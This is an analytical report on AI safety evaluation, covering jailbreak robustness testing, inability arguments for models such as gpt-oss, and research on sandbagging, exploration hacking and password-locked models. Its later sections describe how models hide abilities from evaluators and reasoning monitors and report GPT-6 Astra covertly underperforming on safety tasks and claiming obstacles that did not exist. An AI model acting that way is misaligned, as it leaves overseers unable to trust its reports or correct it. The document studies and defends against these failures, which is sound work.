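OpenAI's newer figures come mainly from its own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to confirm that they no longer worked, and attacked the model with its latest automated red-teaming programs. The reruns are useful for catching mistakes, but they are fixed tests and have the weakness that misled the designers of the twelve defences. One of the results for GPT-5.6 has the same weakness. With the safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search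 found let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none, but that result covers only this one known attack.

### One model, two verdicts

In July 2026, two organisations reached seemingly opposite conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had broken it in every round, while FAR.AI found no flaws in the tests for its leaderboard.

The difference lies mostly in the adversaries. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area. FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses,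 which rules out Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

AISI's experts could study the defence and adapt their attacks. They also tested pre-launch versions, while FAR.AI tested the released model, so the two results are compatible. FAR.AI's null result supports a budget claim about attackers who recombine known tricks without learning from the target. It provides very little evidence about an attacker like AISI, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

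Expert guidance mattered a great deal even among fixed attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. A tester who tried only 50 random combinations would have had about a 40% chance of finding no universal ones and concluding that the model was secure.

FAR.AI's automatic grader is another reason for caution, because it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that humans judged successful, and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The misses can't be quite that evenly spread, because the same method found ten universal biological jailbreaks in an earlier Grok model. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't change how the models compare, which seems right given the size of the gaps. The errors matter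 more when the count of universal jailbreaks is zero, because the grader could have missed one.

### Turning hours into risk

In computer security, a safeguard's *work factor* is the effort needed to break it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to compare the work factor with the resources of a likely attacker. They also warned that it is often impossible to calculate, because an attacker may get in through a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably predict how long it takes to find one. A cipher's designers can count the operations needed to try every key, but there is no such count for a language model's safeguard, so testers have to estimate its work factor by trying to break it.

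Safe-makers have long done the same. In the United States, a safe rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of work by skilled people with tools. But a burglar who opens one such safe has to spend the time again on the next, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for everybody else to use without repeating the work. However, the developer can block the jailbreak once it becomes known, whereas a safe-maker can't fix a safe it has already sold.

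*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a developer could use a red team's hours of work to estimate risk. A red team estimates the effort needed to evade the safeguards. The developer then enters that estimate into a model of how many people would attempt something terrible, how long they would persist, and how much the AI's help would improve their chances. The developer keeps updating the estimate during deployment and responds if the risk rises.

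As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, and each gives up after a random time that averages five hours. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, about 967 of them succeed. If it takes seven hours, about 247 do. If the model's help adds 1 in 10,000 to each successful person's chance of causing a disaster, the stronger safeguard reduces the added risk from one disaster in about 10 years to one in about 40. Making the jailbreak take 42 times as long to find therefore reduces the added risk about fourfold.

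If people give up after an average of one hour instead, only about one attacker a year breaks the seven-hour safeguard. The result depends heavily on the attackers' patience, which no red team measures. It also depends on whether jailbreaks stay secret. If a working jailbreak is public for 36 days of the year, roughly a tenth of the attackers can copy it, and the number who succeed rises from one to about 100. In that case the developer would gain far more by finding and blocking public jailbreaks quickly than by raising the time to break from seven hours to fourteen.

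Real attackers are mostly less skilled than AISI's team, so they should take longer. They also risk losing their accounts, and a single harmful answer may be of little use to them. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. On a deliberately difficult test set, its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the hacking content it was supposed to catch. If the misses were independent, the chance of it missing ten harmful exchanges in a row would be less than one in ten million. With a universal jailbreak, the misses are not independent, because a method that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. Developers therefore worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones, and the budget claim depends heavily on how hard universal jailbreaks are to find.

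### When attackers and targets improve

A time-to-break figure reflects the ability of the attackers available at the time. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Alexander Panfilov and colleagues had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 500 pairings of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The capability gap between the two predicted the success rate fairly well.

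This creates two problems for anyone who relies on a null result. First, human red-teamers improve much more slowly than models do. If the pattern carries over to people, a team that broke the models of 2025 might fail against those of 2028 because the models had outclassed it, and its failure would be almost no evidence that the safeguards were any good. Second, a safeguard that held in 2025 may face attackers in 2028 who have much more capable models to help them. A developer can deal with this by attacking old safeguards with each new model for as long as those safeguards remain in use.

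It isn't clear how far the pattern applies to complete commercial systems. Davies found that models' scores on general ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted AISI's attacks, and attributed the improvements to engineering effort. Both findings could be true if ability helps a model notice that another model is manipulating it, while most resistance to human experts comes from classifiers and monitoring built around the model.

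Developers have begun to build their own stronger attackers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find new attacks by playing against defending models, and reports that it is especially good at prompt injection. Such an attacker can improve along with its targets, but the same company builds both, so they may share blind spots, as two copies of a model might in a debate.

### Safeguards on open models

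Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify the models. These developers can't recall a published model, suspend an attacker's account, or make everyone install a better classifier. The safeguards have to be in the weights and withstand attacks that are invented later. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

An attacker with the weights can also train the safeguards away. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method for training a model to resist this. They reported that the safeguards still worked after hundreds of steps of hostile training in a wide range of tests.

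Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues examined TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Ordinary changes to the attack, hardly adaptive and sometimes as slight as reshuffling the training examples, often made the resistance disappear. The original tests had covered many attacks, but each only with particular settings, and the defences turned out to depend on those settings. Qi and colleagues concluded that developers should claim durability only against a narrow, precisely stated set of attacks.

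Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. This is a stronger result than earlier methods had achieved, and the paper states how much training the attacker was allowed. But an attacker who supplied the missing information in a prompt could still get the model to use it, so the filtering protects only against people who have neither the information nor a tool for finding it.

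## When does a failure to elicit a dangerous ability show that it is absent?

A model that can't do anything dangerous needs no safeguards, however skilled its attackers are. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators try to get it to perform a dangerous task or a harmless substitute, and conclude from its failure that the ability is absent. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers largely relied on such *inability arguments*, whether or not they spelled them out.

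Evaluators depend on the model to display the ability, and it might deliberately underperform. If it always performs as well as it can, evaluators can miss an ability only by testing for the wrong thing or giving the model too little help.

### What the argument assumes

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six premises:

1. A red team has identified the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model.
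2. The team has designed *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which means further training on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out a model's ability to do such tasks.
5. The model will stay incapable for the whole *deployment window*, the period that the safety case covers, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
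6. The red team is about as good at devising dangerous plans as the people and models it stands in for.

Evaluators use proxy tasks in place of tests that would be too dangerous to run. If they worry that a model could survive on the internet by earning money, they might ask it to open an account on a site that pays for small online jobs. A model that can't do this can't support itself that way. Passing the task removes this reason for confidence but doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the model may still be far from able to support itself.

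Goemans and colleagues fill in the first two premises for hacking. Each of their scenarios combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses the model to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. They start with the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Evaluators then check whether the amateur with the model does as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. This works for attacks that resemble past ones. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance, their template relies on monitoring and a commitment to revise the safety case.

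The fourth premise is the least well understood. Clymer and colleagues note that fine-tuning can fail because the examples are too few or too similar, because the training itself goes wrong, or because the model could do the task by a method the examples don't include. They also consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability than failure after supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators train the model on worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for success, which teaches it little if it never succeeds.

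### How much the set-up matters

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test configuration if it omits the prompts, tools and budget. In 2024, researchers at Meta tested whether language models could exploit vulnerable programs. The best scores were 5% on one common type of memory error and 24% on a more advanced set, and the researchers concluded that models were not yet proficient. Two months later, in *Project Naptime*, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google gave models of the same generation a debugger and other tools, let them reason at greater length, and allowed them several attempts. The best scores rose to 100% and 76%.

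More computation at run time also improves performance. On hacking tasks, UK AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens a model may use raises its success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it reflects the token limit as much as the model's ability. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, criticizes evaluations that report a single tight budget for the same reason. Comparisons with people can also be uneven if the people get more time. On PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning research, human experts scored about twice as high as the best AI agent, but joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the experts had four times as long.

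An evaluator can spend extra computation on one long attempt or on many separate ones. Many attempts can make at least one success likely even if each attempt rarely works. After ten failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is still 26%. The benefit of repetition to an attacker depends on the setting. Someone searching public source code for vulnerabilities can try hundreds of times in private, but every failed attack on a live network risks detection.

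UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and, according to The Decoder, treats a result as meaningful only when adding computation no longer helps. This rule is sensible, but it shows only that the method the evaluators scaled up has stopped improving. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, sampling more answers and taking the most common one didn't improve its score on a multiple-choice biology test. On another test, about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better in biology, it beat the expert baseline of 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have reached the wrong conclusion about what the model knew.

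### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, so its safety argument had to cover what others might turn the model into.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that gpt-oss-120b, as released, fell below the company's indicative thresholds for "High" capability. In biology, High means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The company then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

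To answer these questions, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker would be a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first removed the model's refusals, which reduced its general ability only slightly. They then gave it access to a web browser and used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and hacking skills.

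In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of sampling more answers each added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 broke into any of five simulated networks without hints, though Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to break into all five.

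OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so it inferred that even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High. It also found that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those competitors, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. It concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

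I think the inference about hacking is stronger than the one about biology. In the simulated networks, the model performed far below a professional, although better tools might fix many of its failures, such as giving up too soon or mismanaging its time. In biology, the conclusion depended on o3's own rating, and o3 was close to the High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, noted that o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in protocols. A model with scores like o3's therefore stayed below High largely because of one kind of task.

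METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI reran ProtocolQA after fixing faults that had inflated scores, and added training aimed at the skill it tests. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores, but not how OpenAI concluded from them that the model was "below High".

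The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors. The threat model therefore excluded, for example, a biology company that retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions.

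Later work has not settled whether OpenAI was right. Nobody appears to have published an attempt of similar size to push gpt-oss over the threshold. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data, and Wallace and colleagues conceded that an attacker who put such material back might achieve more than their fine-tuning did. They were somewhat reassured that o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology, did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests. But AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering is effective in protein models but does not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Protein models differ a great deal from gpt-oss, so this finding is a reason to make another attempt on gpt-oss, but not evidence of how it would turn out.

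Wallace and colleagues identified a further problem with comparing each release to its rivals. If every new open model scores two points above the last, no single release advances the frontier much, but ten releases raise it by 20 points. Developers therefore also need a fixed threshold, and OpenAI kept its threshold private in this case.

### Margins and expiry dates

Other people will keep finding better ways to use a model after its evaluators stop testing it. Clymer and colleagues address this problem with a *margin of safety*, the gap between the hardest task a model can do and the easiest one that would be dangerous. Evaluators need tasks of graded difficulty to measure this gap, because they can't tell from a score of zero on the hardest task how close the model came to succeeding. The hints in OpenAI's simulated networks provided such easier versions of a task.

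Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds five percentage points, and the developer considers 50% dangerous. An attacker would need six doublings, or 64 times the evaluators' budget, to reach that level. If the price of tokens halves every six months, the evaluators' original spending would buy that many tokens in three years. An evaluator who had tested up to eight times the original budget would have seen the score rise to 35% and could have predicted that it would reach 50% at 64 times.

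In practice, extra computation at run time eventually stops improving a model's performance. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found this plateau in every period it studied, but also found that the largest useful budget grows over time, so a budget that reached the plateau for last year's models may be too small for this year's. It also estimated that a model trained with a tenth as much computation needs about 25 times as much at run time to make up the difference. A smaller model can therefore partly catch up with a dangerous one by using more run-time computation, which a developer can account for in the safety margin.

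A developer can also put an expiry date on the result, so that evaluators have to predict only the next few months of progress. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to require a new assessment before anyone extends the deployment window, as regulators in other industries do when they renew certificates. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

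An expiry date on a safety case is useful only if the developer can withdraw the model when it fails the next assessment. Goemans and colleagues note that an open model needs a more future-proof safety case, since nobody can take every copy offline. Because gpt-oss is an open model, its deployment window has no end, so its safety margin had to be wide enough from the start.

New models need their own tests, because the gap between a model's abilities and a dangerous level can close from one generation to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in July 2026, never broke into it. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run.

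### When the model passes the test

After a result like that, a developer can no longer argue that its model cannot attack a fairly well-defended network. Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop being available in this way. They thought a model able to do half of all economically valuable mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

The change has been less clear-cut for AI research, where the fear is that models could automate the work and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR was persuaded by its own evaluations and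 by the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field since its release.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had *saturated*, meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with less confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

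When models saturate the tests, evaluators have to rely on evidence that is harder to check. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and past trends, along with a few tests of its own. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help rival developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers can rerun a failed hacking test on a public model, but they have to take these conclusions largely on trust.

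OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High capability in biology since July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss. Testers of such models still measure ability, but safety now depends more on the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step up in biological ability. Its most consequential finding was that an early version, tested without the separate classifiers, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

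A developer that gives up the inability argument must therefore show that its safeguards work and are switched on. Anthropic added bioweapon classifiers to its models in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would be of real help to someone trying to make such a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The eleven-month gap would not have mattered if the models had been unable to give such help.

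## What if a model is deliberately holding back?

A sandbagging model underperforms when a high score would lead its developer to retrain it, add safeguards or cancel its release, and performs normally otherwise. Evaluators who fail to elicit a dangerous ability usually suspect weak prompts, too few tokens or poor training examples, but those problems don't depend on what the evaluators will do with the score.

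*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a model deliberately holding back to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions by making them run cleanly under official test conditions but not on the road. The measuring equipment worked, and repeating the test would have given the same clean reading.

Sandbagging therefore undermines the usual ways of checking a test. Evaluators can measure detection power on practice models, or plot scores at several budgets and extrapolate, but both methods assume that the model behaves the same way when the stakes are real. Suppose evaluators find an ability 95% of the time in practice, but a model holds back in half of the tests that decide its release. Their detection power in those tests falls to about 48%, and more practice would not reveal the drop. Repeating a release test helps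 little, because whatever makes the model hold back in one run is also present in the others.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that a sandbagging model does badly on its task on purpose, unlike most forms of misalignment people fear, in which the model tries to do well. This is partly good news because training rewards good performance, so it should gradually remove sandbagging wherever developers can score the work accurately.

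### Hiding an ability and hiding a flaw

A model under test may hide its ability. This undermines the inability argument, especially its premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied on that premise.

A model may also deliberately fail when asked to find flaws in another system. A red-teaming model could leave a jailbreak unreported, a critic in a debate could let a false step pass, and an auditing model could ignore signs of a hidden goal. Null results about safeguards, debated answers and other models' goals could then be misleading, even if everyone knows exactly what the searching model can do.

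The second kind of failure is harder to detect from a model's scores. A model hiding an ability has to fail at a whole category of tasks, but a critic may need to withhold only one flaw. If a critic that normally reports 45 of the 50 flaws in a batch of code reports 44 instead, its detection rate falls from 90% to 88%, and nobody would notice.

### Models locked with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation methods on positive controls, which were language models with hidden abilities they could verify. They trained these *password-locked models* to do well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password and compared the result with what the password unlocked.

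Training on correct worked answers was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single worked answer was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one category of mathematics problems also restored performance on the others, even when the researchers had locked each category with a different password.

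Training on a weaker model's answers, many of them wrong, recovered only part of the ability, and adding more answers didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's early evaluations of Claude 3, which used answers from an earlier Claude model.

When the researchers had no worked answers but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's coding ability. Its success depended on how good the model's visible attempts were. In mathematics, those attempts were so poor that training rarely had a correct solution to reinforce.

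One of the tasks was to explain what was wrong with a piece of faulty code, which is close to what a critic or red-teaming model does. Training on reference explanations never brought the locked models up to the level that the password unlocked, probably because reinforcement learning had made the models better at this task than the reference explanations could. Training a critic on explanations worse than its own may therefore leave part of its skill hidden.

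Password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises on its own. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked after training.

### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were holding back, but real evaluators don't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them distracting habits, such as switching languages mid-argument. A second team of three or four auditors had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

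For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could question the models, read their answers and examine their internals, but not train them. They could train the models during the 80 hours that followed. Throughout, they could compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest.

| Model | What it really was | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
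| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules required a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagger, so the auditors had probably exaggerated their probabilities, but the direction of their judgements was also wrong.

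Reading the models' answers failed because Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. Trying different prompts failed because they raised the scores of honest models about as much as those of sandbaggers. Yew was a copy of the auditors' reference model, padded to look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, so they took Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. In an easier trial game beforehand, they had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

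Training Cedar on a single correct worked answer to a test question restored its full ability on that test, which is how the auditors caught it holding back. The same method worked on Oak, but the researchers confirmed this only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time to try it on hacking tasks.

A model's improvement after training was a poor guide to how much ability it had been hiding. Oak's hacking score rose by 35 percentage points after training, but by only 13 when researchers supplied the password. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, still gained 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task whether or not they suspect it.

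That may be enough for a decision about a model's abilities, since the developer needs to know what the model can do and not why it failed before. It is less satisfactory if the developer also plans to use the model as a critic or auditor, because the model's motives then matter. The game also had only ten models, counting the trial, and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate what share of sandbaggers a typical audit would catch.

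### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Evaluators who have no worked answers have to rely on reinforcement learning, which is vulnerable to exploration hacking. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If the model deliberately fails every attempt, none scores above average, and training has nothing to reinforce.

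Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models with 14 billion parameters to resist in this way. One model normally passed about 65% of the test cases in coding tasks, but only about 20% when a task contained a sign of a safety test. Reinforcement learning hardly raised the lower figure, while the model continued to code well on other tasks. The score of a version with less training in resistance doubled or tripled.

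To simulate the method that OpenAI had used on gpt-oss, the researchers had a second model answer biology questions with a search tool. Reinforcement learning improved its answers when nothing suggested a safety evaluation, but its accuracy fell during training when something did, even though the researchers rewarded correct answers in both settings.

Models resisted training less when they were only instructed to underperform. On a set of programming tasks, one such model recovered its full ability within 100 training steps, while a specially trained one resisted for more than 500. Resistance was also harder on tasks that gave partial credit, because training can use differences in score between attempts. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to prefer graded scores to pass or fail.

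Simple countermeasures still worked. Another AI model, shown only the final code and a short justification, could reliably tell the resisting model from honest but less capable ones. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the resisting model's weights temporarily raised its scores where it had been underperforming and lowered them elsewhere. Training on good examples worked fastest, restoring the biology model's accuracy in ten steps and even the most resistant coding model's performance in about 100.

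Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do so from narrow training. They also tested only one family of models and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, so a different algorithm might have overcome the resistance.

### Do ordinary frontier models hold back?

Researchers had trained or instructed all these models to underperform, so the results show how well the countermeasures work, but not whether they are needed.

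Ordinary models can underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to hit a chosen score on a general-knowledge test. Models with better reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible to such requests. This shows that models are able to hold back, but it is only weak evidence about whether they would do so unasked.

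Jang and colleagues came closer to answering that question by varying how much they told leading models. At most, they told a model that it was in training, that a high score could lead to retraining or shutdown, and how it might respond. Accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects then fell by about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons.

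In a further experiment, 12 models had to discover the facts about their training from files. An AI judge classified 56 of 240 trials (23.3%) as exploration hacking when the files gave the most information, and 43 of 240 (17.9%) when they gave the least. The lower figure fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that current models don't exploration hack spontaneously. However, the judge relied on the models' written reasoning, and many models that reasoned about their training did not then underperform.

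*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found a gap between what models said they would do and what they did. Models underperformed more when their context gave a stronger impression that they were being tested. But on coding tasks, some wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then produced correct code.

The most worrying evidence is from November 2026 and concerns a model in ordinary use. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of OpenAI's report on the problem, GPT-6 Astra completed 40% fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research than when they were presented as capabilities research. This gap grew during reinforcement learning. The model reported obstacles that did not exist, and the systems that monitored its reasoning for misalignment did not flag it.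 In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such behaviour extremely alarming even if the model is not directly dangerous, because a model that sabotages safety research could help to make its successors misaligned.

This evidence mainly concerns models that search for flaws, since red-teaming, criticism and auditing are all safety research. If the same shortfall applied to a search with 90% detection power, the true power would be 54%. Finding nothing would then lower a 20% chance of a flaw to about 10%, whereas users assuming 90% power would calculate 2.4%.

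The finding doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra hides dangerous abilities or follows a plan, since a habit picked up in training could produce the same shortfall. An AI-written comment on the same page puts the rate of silent withholding in real use at only 0.25%. That figure is an average over all uses, though, and the rate could be much higher in safety work, which is a small part of what people ask a model to do.

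### What each remedy assumes

Training on known good answers has the best record, but it requires answers to the same kind of task. In the auditing game, a worked answer to a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar was holding back almost everywhere. Training on other subjects didn't help with Oak, which held back only on hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either model.

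The answers can come from a weaker model. Jang and colleagues restored their coding model with quality-filtered solutions from a model less than a third of its size. Greenblatt and colleagues got much worse results when many of a weak model's answers were wrong. Being able to pick out good answers may therefore be more useful than having a highly capable source of them.

Success on models that were made to sandbag can also be misleading. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* found that its training methods stopped models from sandbagging only because they made the models less likely to obey the instructions to sandbag. The same training might not stop a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

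Evaluators can instead present one task in two ways. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a clearly harmless test but, in one version, tells the model that the test measures a dangerous ability. The score on the plain version is the missing baseline, and a lower score on the labelled version suggests sandbagging. The comparison of safety research with capabilities research exposed GPT-6 Astra's shortfall in a similar way. The method works only if the model believes the label and does its best on the plain version.

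Some evaluators check whether a model scores worse than it would by guessing. On a 100-question multiple-choice test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or less would occur by luck only about once in 7,000 tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use this principle to identify patients who feign memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. That tends to produce scores near chance, similar to those of a model that doesn't know the answers.

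Adding noise to a model's weights can reveal a hidden ability only if whatever suppresses the ability is more fragile than the ability itself. This seems to be true of some models, but the signal can be faint. For the two sandbagging models in the auditing game, the best score under noise averaged about 9% above the normal score on tasks where they were holding back, and 4% above it where they weren't. The results varied too much for an auditor to safely judge a model by them.

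Reading a model's reasoning exposes sandbagging if the model has to think about it in words and does so honestly. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without such reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's monitors detected nothing wrong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, so this method may become less reliable as developers come to need it more.

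Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In the auditing game, one such detector gave consistently high readings on Cedar. The auditors didn't trust it enough to act on it, partly because it also reacted to harmless double negatives in Baobab's answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such detectors vary from model to model and generalise poorly to new types of deception.

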